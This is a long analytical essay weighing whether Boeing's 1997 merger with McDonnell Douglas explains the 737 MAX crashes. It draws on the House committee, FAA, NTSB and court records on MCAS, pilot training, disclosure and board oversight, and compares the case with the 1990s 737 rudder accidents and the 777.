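The stated reason for moving the headquarters is believable, and it makes the move a consequence of the merger, regardless of anyone's views on engineering. Boeing had little need for a neutral location when it earned three-quarters of its revenue from airliners. After it bought Rockwell's defence business and merged with McDonnell Douglas, it had large operations in California and St. Louis whose managers might have resented being run from Seattle.

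The headquarters move to Chicago is harder to connect to the 737 MAX. The people who designed the aircraft and the managers they dealt with every day worked around Seattle. Distance mattered most for decisions that only executives in Chicago could make, such as how much to spend on new aircraft. It may also have kept Boeing's leaders from hearing about problems by chance in a corridor or factory, though nobody has shown that they would have heard about MCAS that way.

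Reporting lines are a more direct mechanism. Until the board changed this after the crashes, Boeing's engineers reported first to the business managers of the aircraft they worked on and second to the company's chief engineer. Managers with delivery dates to meet therefore had more say over an engineer's work and career than the chief engineer, who was responsible for engineering standards. This is nearly the opposite of the independent reporting line that Andrew Hopkins recommends. Yet the arrangement is evidence against the merger only if engineers reported differently before 1997. Plenty of manufacturers organize staff around products, and Boeing could have done so for ordinary reasons, such as getting the people who design a wing to talk to the people who build it.

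### The board and the Delaware lawsuit

After the crashes, shareholders brought a derivative suit against Boeing's directors, in which they sued on behalf of the company and any money would go to it. In September 2021 the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles disputes about companies incorporated in that state, allowed their main claim to go ahead. To succeed, they would have had to show that the directors had acted in bad faith, and not just carelessly, by either making no real effort to set up a system for monitoring safety or ignoring warnings.

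According to the ruling, no board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk, but mainly financial risk. The full board did not discuss safety regularly, and managers had no procedure for bringing safety problems to it. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's executives in their role as officers.

The court ruled on the pleadings, before any trial. At that stage a judge has to assume that the facts shareholders allege are true and draw reasonable inferences in their favour, so the court never found that the directors had acted in bad faith. The facts about committees are more reliable than untested allegations, because shareholders had used their legal right to inspect company documents before they sued, and those documents would show whether a committee existed.

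The two sides then settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid to Boeing, according to the Associated Press' *Judge OKs Boeing settlement with investors over 737 Max*. The sum was perhaps a record for this kind of claim in Delaware, according to K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022). Boeing had spent as much on buybacks every ten days in 2018. The directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to keep the jobs of chairman and chief executive separate, report publicly on safety every year, and give employees who do certification work for the FAA an ombudsperson for at least five years, according to Carrier Management (2021).

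Boeing's board had no safety committee even before the merger. In 1994, its standing committees covered audit, pay, finance, and organization and nominations. The company was then finishing the 777, which went on to have an excellent safety record, so the lack of a safety committee was not enough to produce an unsafe aircraft. Perhaps the earlier directors could rely on executives who had built their careers in the airliner business and worked near its operations. Boeing gradually gave up that informal protection without adding a formal safeguard to replace it.

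On 17 December 2018, seven weeks after the Lion Air crash, Boeing's board raised the dividend by 20% and authorized up to $20 billion of further share buybacks.

### Could a company with record profits have been under pressure?

Boeing was not short of money in the years around the 737 MAX's entry into service. Boeing (2018) announced record operating cash flow of $13.3 billion for 2017 and a record 763 airliner deliveries. Boeing (2019) reported higher operating cash flow for 2018 and the company's first year of revenue above $100 billion. People who doubt that financial pressure contributed to the crashes can reasonably ask why a company with this much cash would cut corners.

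When Boeing chose the 737 MAX in 2011, it was still paying for the 787, and its most profitable years came later. It settled the MAX's configuration in 2013, flew a prototype in January 2016 and won approval in March 2017. Lazonick and Sakinç's figures imply that profits averaged more than $6 billion a year from 2013, so Boeing was comfortably profitable for most of the development.

Profitable companies can still put themselves under pressure by promising higher profits or payouts. Stonecipher had pushed for an after-tax profit margin of 7%, which Boeing had not reached since the 1970s. In 2016, Boeing's leaders committed to giving shareholders all of the company's *free cash flow*, the cash left after running costs and investment, and Muilenburg pledged to double profit margins to the mid-teens. After such a commitment, any extra month of testing leaves less money for shareholders. Comparing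 shareholder returns with those of 24 other companies has a similar effect, because even good returns can fall short if the other companies do better.

The reply shows that high profits don't rule out financial pressure, but it explains less about the 737 MAX. The 2016 targets came three years after Boeing had settled the aircraft's configuration, so they could have affected only the last stretch of testing and certification. The program was under more direct pressure before then. According to Larcker and Tayan, managers put countdown clocks for the aircraft's milestones in conference rooms, and engineers heard that a single day's delay could cost a great deal. Boeing had also promised Southwest $1 million off each aircraft if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

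The promise to Southwest is hard to count as evidence for either side of the argument. Boeing chose to make it, but a large customer wanted it and Boeing faced competition from Airbus. Even if Boeing had never bought back shares, an engineer who suggested a change that might require simulator training would have had to contend with the contract.

### Which changes came after the merger

The dates do not line up neatly behind the merger.

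| Change | Date | Chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Share-price hurdles for two top executives | December 1993 | Shrontz |
| Share-price hurdles for executives generally | 1998 | Condit |
| Buybacks become routine | Within a year of the merger | Condit |
| Bonuses for non-union staff based on financial results | January 2000 | Condit |
| Headquarters moves to Chicago | 2001 | Condit |
| Plan for risk-sharing partners on the 787 | By March 2003 | Condit |
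| Pay tied to shareholder returns at other companies | 2014 | McNerney |
| Commitment to return all free cash flow; higher margin target | 2016 | Muilenburg |

Most of the changes came within six years of the merger, and none of the dated ones happened during Stonecipher's 15 months as chief executive. He was second in command when several of them were made and no doubt argued for them. But Condit, then chief executive, could have refused, and most of the directors who approved the new pay scheme came from the Boeing side.

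The sequence of events supports the view that, for the workforce, structural changes came first and cultural change followed. Executives' pay changed within months of the merger, but engineers were still resisting the new priorities in 2000, and the employees most comfortable with those priorities were the ones who joined later. Boeing's directors, however, seem to have begun believing in shareholder value independently of McDonnell Douglas, as the 1993 stock options suggest. McDonnell Douglas then brought the practice of share buybacks and an executive who was keen to use it. McNerney and Muilenburg had never worked at McDonnell Douglas, yet both tightened the financial targets when they could have loosened them.

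## Investigations of the two 737 MAX crashes

Tighter financial targets could have contributed to the crashes only by changing what people did on the 737 MAX programme. The most direct evidence on whether that happened comes from official investigators, who read the programme's e-mails, meeting notes and test results. Their findings also help to separate four explanations that critics of Boeing tend to conflate. People may have given way to pressure over cost and schedule, which is the only explanation of the four that links directly to the merger. Boeing may have divided responsibility so finely that nobody saw the whole problem. Engineers may have sincerely believed something false, or somebody may have hidden what they knew.

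The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure held the widest inquiry. Its Democratic staff collected about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and formally interviewed two dozen people, though they never managed to interview Mark Forkner, the Boeing pilot whom prosecutors later charged. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said in its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) that Boeing had been under pressure both to compete with Airbus and to "deliver profits for Wall Street". His staff's findings support the first claim much better than the second, because the pressure they document on the programme was mostly to keep up with the A320neo. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps,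 House Says*. That is a fair reason to discount the report's strong language, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own e-mails.

### The promise about pilot training

In 2011, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 and openly acknowledged that it was under commercial pressure from Airbus. By the end of that August, five airlines had committed to 496 of the re-engined jets.

The 737 MAX appealed to airlines partly because their existing 737 pilots would need little extra training. The FAA grades such "differences training" from Level A, which may require only reading a bulletin, to Level E, which requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. Boeing wanted nothing above Level B, which pilots can complete with lectures or a computer course and a test. Michael Teal, the programme's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that this was a "design objective",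 so it limited what engineers could put in the aircraft.

Boeing's December 2011 contract with Southwest set a penalty of $1 million per aircraft if the 737 MAX required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more aircraft, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing earned $12–15 million on each 737 MAX, which makes the penalty about 7–8% of the profit per aircraft, a serious but hardly ruinous sum. The threat to sales may have mattered more. In February 2015 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 warned that simulator training would be "unrecoverable" for some customers, because they did not have enough simulators.

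The goal of avoiding simulator training influenced decisions about safety equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed adding synthetic airspeed, a 787 feature that calculates the plane's speed so that a computer can compare it with the measured speed. Managers refused because of the cost and because the change might lead to simulator training. In July 2014 Boeing announced that pilots would not need a simulator. The FAA did not decide the matter until August 2016, when it provisionally agreed to Level B training and estimated that the course would take about two hours. When colleagues discussed simulator training in March 2017, Forkner, by then chief technical pilot, wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". He talked one airline out of simulator training, and in December 2017 he told a colleague that his efforts saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

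This is the investigators' clearest evidence that money affected safety. It is less clear how much harm each cost-saving measure did. Synthetic airspeed might have cleared up one of several false warnings that confused the pilots, but it would not have stopped MCAS. In 2012, Boeing also cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics, but nobody has shown that those hours would have exposed the fault.

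### Why MCAS relied on one sensor

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to meet an approval requirement for how the control column feels. A test pilot has to fly a *wind-up turn*, a tightening turn at a high angle of attack, and the pull needed on the column must change smoothly. On the MAX, which had larger engines mounted further forward, pilots felt the resistance slacken. Engineers tried small metal vanes on the wings, which didn't solve the problem, and then chose software that would push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable surface at the tail.

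Boeing had already shown that it could build a safer MCAS, on the KC-46, an Air Force refuelling tanker. That version used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once each time it activated, and had limited power. A pilot could stop it by pulling back on the stick. The 737 MAX version used one sensor per flight, alternating between the left and the right, and could activate repeatedly.

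Manufacturers rate each possible failure by its consequences. A failure is *catastrophic* if it would be expected to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft, and FAA guidance advises that no single failed part should be able to cause such a failure. Designs can be simpler where the possible failures are rated less severe. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would take it for a *runaway stabilizer*, a fault they already knew about, and respond within about four seconds. On that assumption, the failure was not dangerous enough for MCAS to need a second sensor.

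In November 2012, two Boeing pilots tested their response to an MCAS failure in a simulator. One, with help from a colleague, reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten and found the outcome catastrophic. An engineer then asked whether pilots trained on MCAS would react quickly enough to justify the milder rating, or whether Boeing should assume some would not and rate the failure as catastrophic. Boeing kept the milder rating. It later removed MCAS from the manuals, so pilots lacked the knowledge that the engineer's more optimistic option depended on.

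The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure treats Boeing's failure to tell the FAA about this test as part of a "culture of concealment". Boeing had copied the result into six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives had seen one or more of them. No rule required the company to pass them on. Boeing's staff were probably not trying to hide the result, since they kept copying it. They seem to have stopped finding it alarming, perhaps because it came from one pilot in one extreme manoeuvre and the same documents gave four seconds as typical. Teal and the programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, both said they had never heard of it.

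The FAA had made the same mistake as Boeing. Its guidance allowed pilots about three or four seconds to respond, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, could find no study to support that figure. Evidence from past accidents suggested that pilots often take much longer. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also found that Boeing had simulated MCAS activating by mistake, but without the other effects of a failed sensor, including a stall warning and false speed and altitude readings. The pilots in both crashes had to recognize a familiar fault while facing all of these.

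The mistaken belief that pilots would cope is therefore the best explanation for the single sensor, and it is a good argument for the other-causes reading. Financial pressure may have made the belief easier to hold, since doubting it also put the training goal at risk. That is an inference from Boeing's incentives, and nobody in the e-mails makes the connection.

### "An addition to speed trim"

Cost was an explicit motive in how Boeing described MCAS to outsiders. In May 2013, a group of employees discussed dropping the name because "every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost". According to the minutes, if they stressed that MCAS was a new function, there might be a "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to keep calling it MCAS inside the company and to present it externally as an addition to speed trim, an existing 737 function that also adjusts the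 stabilizer. An authorized representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed.

Boeing replied to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that it had repeatedly told regulators and airlines about MCAS by name and described it to them as new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing disclosed MCAS and that it was technically part of the speed trim system, but they object to Boeing's emphasis. Two other inquiries support their complaint. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that because Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would rarely activate, FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that FAA specialists could not have learned from Boeing's documents what data MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

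The plan was to disclose selectively to save money, which is worse than a misunderstanding but less serious than hiding the system. No senior manager attended the meeting, and nobody seems to have ordered the attendees to save money this way. They had absorbed the training goal so well that they worked out its implications themselves. The structure-first reading predicts this behaviour, because the programme had set a target and people far below the executives adjusted to it.

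### The changes of March 2016

Test pilots later found that the 737 MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS work at lower speeds and move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, about four times the original 0.6. The first version could act only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. There is little g-force to detect at low speed, so Boeing dropped the g-force requirement, The Seattle Times reported in June 2019. A single false angle-of-attack reading could now trigger MCAS in ordinary flight.

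After Boeing changed MCAS to work at low speeds, it did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if parts of the system failed. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it also did not update its certification plans to describe the change. Boeing says it told the FAA about the change several times, and that FAA staff saw MCAS operate at low speeds on test flights. Both accounts could be true, since the FAA staff on a test flight were not necessarily the ones assessing the system's safety or deciding what pilots needed to know.

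Teal told the committee's staff that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. He had trusted the engineers. As chief project engineer he was responsible for the design, but no engineers reported to him. His account of the reporting lines does not quite match the usual description of Boeing, in which engineers answered first to their programme's business managers. About two months before he approved the redesign, Boeing had rewarded him with restricted stock after the aircraft made its first flight on schedule.

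A few hours after the approval, Forkner e-mailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and training material. He wrote that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope", but the newly approved redesign had made that false. The FAA official who agreed to the removal did not learn about the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee's staff could not establish that Forkner knew about the redesign, or that anyone had coordinated the approval and the e-mail, although the timing looks damning. Teal and Leverkuhn thought someone should have told him but weren't sure whether anyone had.

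Muilenburg later defended the removal by saying that manuals should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft rather than details of its systems. The principle is reasonable, since a manual that describes everything is hard to use in an emergency. But it does not explain the 2013 minutes, in which the reasons for playing down MCAS were certification, training and cost.

### Questions inside Boeing

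Several engineers noticed the problem before the aircraft entered service. In December 2015 one of them, also an authorized representative, asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his adjustments to the stabilizer, and the same engineer wanted Boeing to look into it. When somebody asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, a colleague answered, incorrectly, that "MCAS shuts down immediately". Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that he didn't think so, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. This is roughly what happened in both crashes.

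Boeing engineers met on 22 June 2016 and made a small adjustment to stop MCAS interfering with the pilot's trim. They concluded that a false reading would trigger other systems too, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that there was "no need to redesign". They planned no extra flight tests. Boeing later told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that its experts had drawn on their collective experience in judging that crews would manage.

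In these exchanges, engineers asked good questions, and other engineers and test pilots gave them wrong answers. This does not fit the popular account of accountants overruling engineers, in which nobody would have dared to ask or a manager would have refused to pay for a fix. The 2013 rejection of synthetic airspeed is a much better example of financial priorities defeating engineering, because the managers who rejected it gave cost as a reason.

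Pressure could still have affected how thoroughly people answered the concerns. By June 2016 the aircraft was in flight testing, with certification planned for the following year, and a second sensor would have required new software and new tests. The e-mails cannot show whether the same engineers would have considered the concerns more carefully with another six months. The authorized representative who had raised them did not take them to the FAA. In the survey that autumn, 29% of representatives feared the consequences of reporting undue pressure, but nobody has established that he was afraid, and he may have accepted his colleagues' reassurance.

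### What the FAA examined

The FAA could have caught the error. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the programme's 91 certification plans to Boeing. It had at first kept approval of the two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but it delegated one to Boeing's unit in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the aircraft in March 2017. FAA staff and Boeing had written 88 *issue papers*, which work through unusual features of a design, but none was about MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that an issue paper on MCAS would probably have shown that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots control with the column.

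Several FAA offices each knew something about MCAS, but according to the inspector general, the agency did not fully understand how it worked until it reviewed its own certification process in January 2019. The agency's draft report found no violation of the rules. If Boeing complied and the aircraft was still dangerous, the rules were inadequate, and another manufacturer could have made the same mistake under them.

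The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also reports that FAA managers sometimes sided with Boeing against their own specialists, for instance over lightning protection on the 787. This does not appear to have happened with MCAS, because none of the specialists understood it well enough to object.

### The alert that most aircraft lacked

Each 737 MAX was supposed to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, which tells pilots that the two angle-of-attack sensors give different readings. A supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, had mistakenly tied the alert to an optional cockpit display in its software, so the alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing publicly blamed the supplier, but it had tested the software itself in July 2015 and missed the fault.

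Boeing discovered the fault in the alert in August 2017. It decided to delay the fix until 2020, when it planned to update the software for a new model, and an authorized representative agreed. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. By the time of the first crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert.

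By then Boeing was concealing what had begun as an honest error. The evidence of concealment is clearer here than for the simulator test, because Boeing knew that its customers' manual was wrong. Its motive is less certain. Postponing the fix was convenient and presumably cheaper, but neither Boeing nor the FAA regarded the alert as critical to safety. The committee's staff count the inoperative alert among three missed chances to catch the faulty sensor before the Lion Air plane's last flight. A working alert might have led mechanics to the sensor the night before, but it would have been less useful to pilots who had never heard of MCAS.

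### Between the crashes

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent pilots a bulletin about unwanted movements of the stabilizer. The FAA issued an emergency order the next day. Neither document named MCAS, although the FAA had deleted the name from a draft. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked.

In December the FAA estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the 737 MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came three months later. Officials had reasoned that 15 crashes spread over decades made one in the next few months fairly unlikely, and that pilots now had instructions. But the estimate depended on assumptions about pilots that the first crash had already called into question.

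Boeing told the FAA that same month that it had not tested combinations of failures in the simulator or redone its failure analysis after the 2016 changes. Yet in January 2019 it maintained that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the manuals were still valid, and it asked for Level A training, the lightest level. The FAA replied on 1 March that the new software might not qualify and that Boeing was proceeding "at risk". Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed nine days later.

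DeFazio said in a statement from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that Boeing and the FAA had both "gambled with public safety" in this period. Boeing had a financial interest in keeping the aircraft flying and limiting pilot training, but it had made the same claims before the accident, and its staff may still have believed them. The FAA had no such interest, and poor communication explains more of its conduct than commercial pressure does. Ali Bahrami, its head of aviation safety, told the committee a year later that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate of 15 crashes.

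### Maintenance and pilots

Some people put more of the blame on the airlines. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, argued in *The New York Times Magazine* in September 2019 that a competent crew should have been able to handle the failure, and that fast-growing airlines had been putting badly prepared pilots in the cockpit.

Lion Air's record partly supports this argument. The European Union barred the airline from its airspace from 2007 to 2016. A Florida repair shop had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and the FAA later revoked the shop's certificate. The mechanic who installed the sensor supplied photographs as proof of testing, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, MCAS activated and the crew regained control by switching off power to the stabilizer. The captain recorded several warnings in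 the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the crew of flight 610 could not learn from it how the earlier crew had regained control. Indonesia's final report, published in October 2019, listed nine contributing factors, including these lapses and the design of MCAS. It also described a first officer who struggled with emergency procedures he should have known by heart.

The disagreement over Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 was sharper because the pilots already had Boeing's instructions. They left the engines close to takeoff power, and the resulting speed made the stabilizer very hard to move by hand. The captain had not trained on the airline's 737 MAX simulator, and the first officer had only 207 hours on 737s. Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS in their final report of December 2022. The NTSB agreed that MCAS had contributed to the crash, but said the investigators had neglected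 the crew's performance and that correct handling could have saved the aircraft. France's investigation bureau made a similar criticism.

Ethiopian investigators and the NTSB also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical defect dating from production, whereas the NTSB thought a foreign object, most likely a bird, had broken off the vane. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the 737 factory, had warned Boeing that schedule pressure was damaging quality. He later testified that when he said the military would stop work in such conditions, the general manager replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". If the sensor left the factory defective, production pressure could have contributed directly to the crash. If a bird hit it, Pierson's account is still strong evidence of Boeing's priorities but doesn't help explain this accident.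 The NTSB's explanation seems more likely, since sensors on the nose are easy to hit. Bloomberg counted at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment had damaged such sensors on American aircraft.

The main reply to the argument about pilots is that manufacturers are supposed to allow for human error. In 2019 the NTSB examined the two fatal flights and the Denpasar flight and found that all three crews responded differently from how Boeing had assumed. Inexperience does not explain this very well, since the captain of flight 610 had more than 5,100 hours on 737s, the first officer more than 4,200, and the Ethiopian captain more than 5,500. The Denpasar crew, which survived, had a third pilot in the cockpit who recognized what was happening. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the House Committee on Transportation and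 Infrastructure that designers should not leave "inadvertent traps" for pilots to overcome.

Better maintenance or a better-trained crew might have prevented either crash, but a second sensor would very probably have prevented both. Boeing sold the aircraft to growing airlines around the world, including 201 to Lion Air, on the promise that their pilots would need very little training. If weak training was a major cause of the crashes, Boeing's campaign against simulator training was a worse mistake than it first appears.

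### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it in compensation to airlines and less than a tenth as a criminal penalty. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. The department said it was lenient partly because the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees, and was not facilitated by senior managers.

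That finding gives Boeing's defenders limited support, because "misconduct" referred only to the deception charged, which concerned what two men told one part of the FAA. It did not include the single sensor, the missing failure analysis or the unsent notice about the alert. The wording was also part of a settlement, so prosecutors never had to defend it at a trial. The finding does count against the strong claim that executives ordered employees to lie to the FAA about MCAS.

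Prosecutors then charged Forkner. In November 2016 he had found in a simulator that MCAS was activating at low speed, and he messaged a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. Two months later he asked the FAA to remove MCAS from another document, the table of differences that pilots have to learn. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him on all four counts of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. Boeing had admitted the deception for which he was tried, but no individual has been convicted over the crashes.

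An acquittal means the jury had reasonable doubt, so it does not establish that Forkner was candid. But his defence fits the rest of the evidence. If the chief technical pilot discovered the redesign by accident eight months after managers approved it, the failure to tell him was at least as important as anything he failed to tell the FAA. He also had a strong reason not to speak up once he knew, because his department had won an award that September for achieving Level B.

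In May 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, the Justice Department decided that Boeing had broken its 2021 deferred prosecution agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal that December. In May 2025 the department agreed not to prosecute, in return for Boeing's commitment to pay or invest about $1.1 billion. O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, saying that he did not think the agreement served the public interest but that he had no power to refuse the dismissal. Some of the victims' families asked an appeals court to overturn it. Under the 2025 agreement Boeing avoided a trial and a conviction, so no criminal court has tested the evidence against the company.

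### How far back the investigations go

None of these inquiries traces a particular decision on the 737 MAX to the merger, and most were not meant to. Crash investigators look for ways to prevent another accident, the Joint Authorities Technical Review examined certification, and prosecutors needed to prove a fraud. The inspector general's account covers the certification of the 737 MAX and what followed. Their omission of the 1997 merger is therefore not evidence that it was harmless.

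The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure discussed the merger separately from its findings about design. Its staff list the senior people on the 737 MAX programme and their jobs, but don't say whether any of them came from McDonnell Douglas. They compare the MAX with one earlier aircraft, the 787, which regulators grounded in 2013 after problems with its lithium batteries. The NTSB found that Boeing had made faulty safety assumptions, that its authorized representatives had missed serious deficiencies, and that the FAA had supervised poorly. All three failures recurred on the 737 MAX. This suggests that MCAS was more than bad luck on one programme, but the evidence of a pattern goes back only to the development of the 787, several years after the merger.

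Connecting the decisions to the merger takes evidence from outside the investigations, and some are easier to connect than others.

| Decision | Best-supported explanation | What the merger might add |
|---|---|---|
| Re-engine the 737, 2011 | Competition with Airbus | Outsourcing and overruns on the 787 left less capacity for a new design |
| Avoid simulator training | Money | Little, if airlines with 737 fleets would have asked any management for it |
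| Use one sensor | Mistaken belief about pilots | Little that anyone has documented |
| Describe MCAS as speed trim, 2013 | Money, through selective disclosure | Staff more used to thinking about cost |
| Increase its authority, 2016 | Divided responsibility | Weaker engineering authority, if reporting lines changed after 1997 |
| Remove it from manuals, 2016 | The training goal and divided responsibility; deception disputed | The same as for the training goal |
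| Say nothing about the alert, 2017 | Concealment of an earlier error | Unclear |
| Keep flying, 2018–19 | Mistaken belief, with a financial interest on Boeing's side | Greater attention to the share price |

The merger best explains the decisions driven by competition and cost, namely the choice of aircraft and the determination to avoid simulator training, but these are mostly not the decisions that made the aircraft dangerous. MCAS relied on one sensor, could activate repeatedly and moved the stabilizer farther after a redesign. That fatal combination came mainly from a false assumption about how quickly pilots would respond, which Boeing's engineers, its test pilots and the FAA all shared, and from the approval of the redesign by someone who did not understand the system. Financial priorities still contributed to the deaths because they kept pilots from learning about MCAS, and pilots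 who did not know it existed were even less likely to respond as quickly as assumed.

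## Comparisons with Boeing before 1997 and with other aircraft makers

Boeing falsely assumed that pilots would recognize an MCAS fault and correct it in time. It had earlier made a similar assumption about the original 737's rudder, the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. The company defended that rudder design through most of the 1990s, largely before McDonnell Douglas's managers arrived.

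### The 737 rudder accidents

United Airlines flight 585 rolled and dived into the ground near Colorado Springs on 3 March 1991, killing 25 people. USAir flight 427 did the same near Pittsburgh on 8 September 1994, killing 132. Both planes were 737s approaching to land.

The weakness in the 737's rudder went back to the 1960s, according to The Seattle Times' *Safety at issue* (1996). Boeing launched the 737 in 1965, over its president's objections, to catch up with the Douglas DC-9, which had a two-year lead. The aircraft needed a big rudder to keep it straight if one engine failed on takeoff, but if the rudder swung all the way over by itself, it could throw the aircraft into a dive. Douglas had fitted the DC-9 with a device that limited such movements in flight, and Boeing's 727 had a rudder in two halves, so that one could counteract the other. The 737's rudder had a single panel and essentially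 a single control unit. The FAA required that no single failure should cause a crash, and Boeing satisfied the agency with an analysis that put the odds of a full, uncommanded swing at one in a billion.

Boeing blamed the first crash on a freak wind off the Rocky Mountains and suggested that in the second, a pilot had suffered a seizure or overreacted to turbulence from another aircraft. To support the turbulence theory, Boeing persuaded the NTSB to run flight tests. They showed instead that below about 190 knots, a pilot could not level the wings against a fully deflected rudder by turning the control wheel. Boeing had told pilots for almost thirty years that they could do this at speeds as low as 160 knots. The Seattle Times' *Safety agencies struggle over 737* (1996) explains that the flight simulators contained the same mistake, so the NTSB's chairman, who was not a pilot, recovered easily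 when Boeing invited him to try one after the Pittsburgh crash.

In June 1996 another 737 swerved violently near Richmond, Virginia, and its captain barely kept control. A Boeing test pilot told him that he had probably overreacted. That October the NTSB recommended 14 changes. The Seattle Times reported that Boeing's resistance had delayed them by 19 months. In March 1999 the NTSB concluded that a valve on the USAir flight had probably jammed and reversed the rudder, so that it went left when the pilot pressed the right pedal. It thought the same had happened in the other two cases. Boeing had redesigned the valve by then, but the board wanted a proper backup for the whole rudder system.

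Boeing agreed to a full redesign of the 737's rudder control in September 2000. CBS News reported that Boeing and the FAA had "staunchly resisted" a redesign until that year, and put the cost at about $250 million. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA Orders Boeing to Redesign, Retrofit 737 Rudder Control* estimated the new parts at $50,000–60,000 per aircraft, roughly a tenth of one per cent of the price of a new 737. Even then, the head of the 737 programme stressed that the type's safety record was twice as good as the world average for jets (Boeing (2000)).

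Before the merger, therefore, Boeing had already accepted a single point of failure, relied on a reassuring calculation, trusted pilots too much and been ready to blame them afterwards. The rudder case is evidence against the claim that McDonnell Douglas brought these habits to Boeing. It was also the merged company, with Stonecipher as president, that finally paid for the redesign, though under orders from the FAA.

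However, Boeing had a better excuse for its handling of the rudder fault in the 1990s than for MCAS. The rudder fault left almost no trace, the USAir aircraft's recorder stored only 11 kinds of data, and the NTSB called rudder reversals extremely rare in 92 million hours of flying, so an honest engineer could have doubted the evidence for years. With MCAS, Boeing already had a worrying simulator test, written questions from its own engineers and a safer version of the system on a tanker. The rudder case shows that the old Boeing could be stubborn about a bad design, but not that it would have approved MCAS.

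### Cost-cutting and the 777

People who praise the old Boeing usually have the 777 in mind. Boeing launched it in 1990 and put it into service in 1995. Its design teams combined people from different disciplines, who had worked separately in most earlier programmes. Condit ran the programme before he became chief executive. Unlike the 737, the 777 has several control units driving its rudder, so the others can compensate if one fails.

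Boeing developed the 777 while cutting costs hard under its chief executive, Frank Shrontz, a lawyer with a Harvard business degree. By 1996 the company employed about 30,000 fewer people in Washington state than at its 1989 peak, according to The Seattle Times' *The Shrontz Years* (1996). In the year the 777 entered service, Boeing planned to cut 12,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, and to reduce manufacturing costs by 25% over five years (Los Angeles Times (1995)). Shrontz said he would have liked to start "cultural change" earlier. He was therefore trying to change Boeing's culture, partly to save money, well before Stonecipher said he intended to, and the company produced one of its best aircraft at the same time.

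The 777's teams were a structural change, so they give some support to the structure-first reading. On the 737 MAX, responsibility for MCAS was so divided that the manager who approved its redesign did not know it relied on one sensor. A team that included the people who wrote the software, assessed failures and wrote the manuals would have had a better chance of noticing. But it is easy to credit the teams in hindsight for the 777's success, and Boeing also had the advantage of designing that aircraft from scratch.

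In the few years when the 777 and the rudder dispute overlapped, Boeing took great care over a new aircraft while arguing that nothing was wrong with an old one. This makes it hard to describe Boeing as having a single culture, and incentives explain the contrast better. Fixing a flaw before the first delivery makes an aircraft easier to sell, while admitting a flaw in 2,700 aircraft already in service invites lawsuits and an expensive refit.

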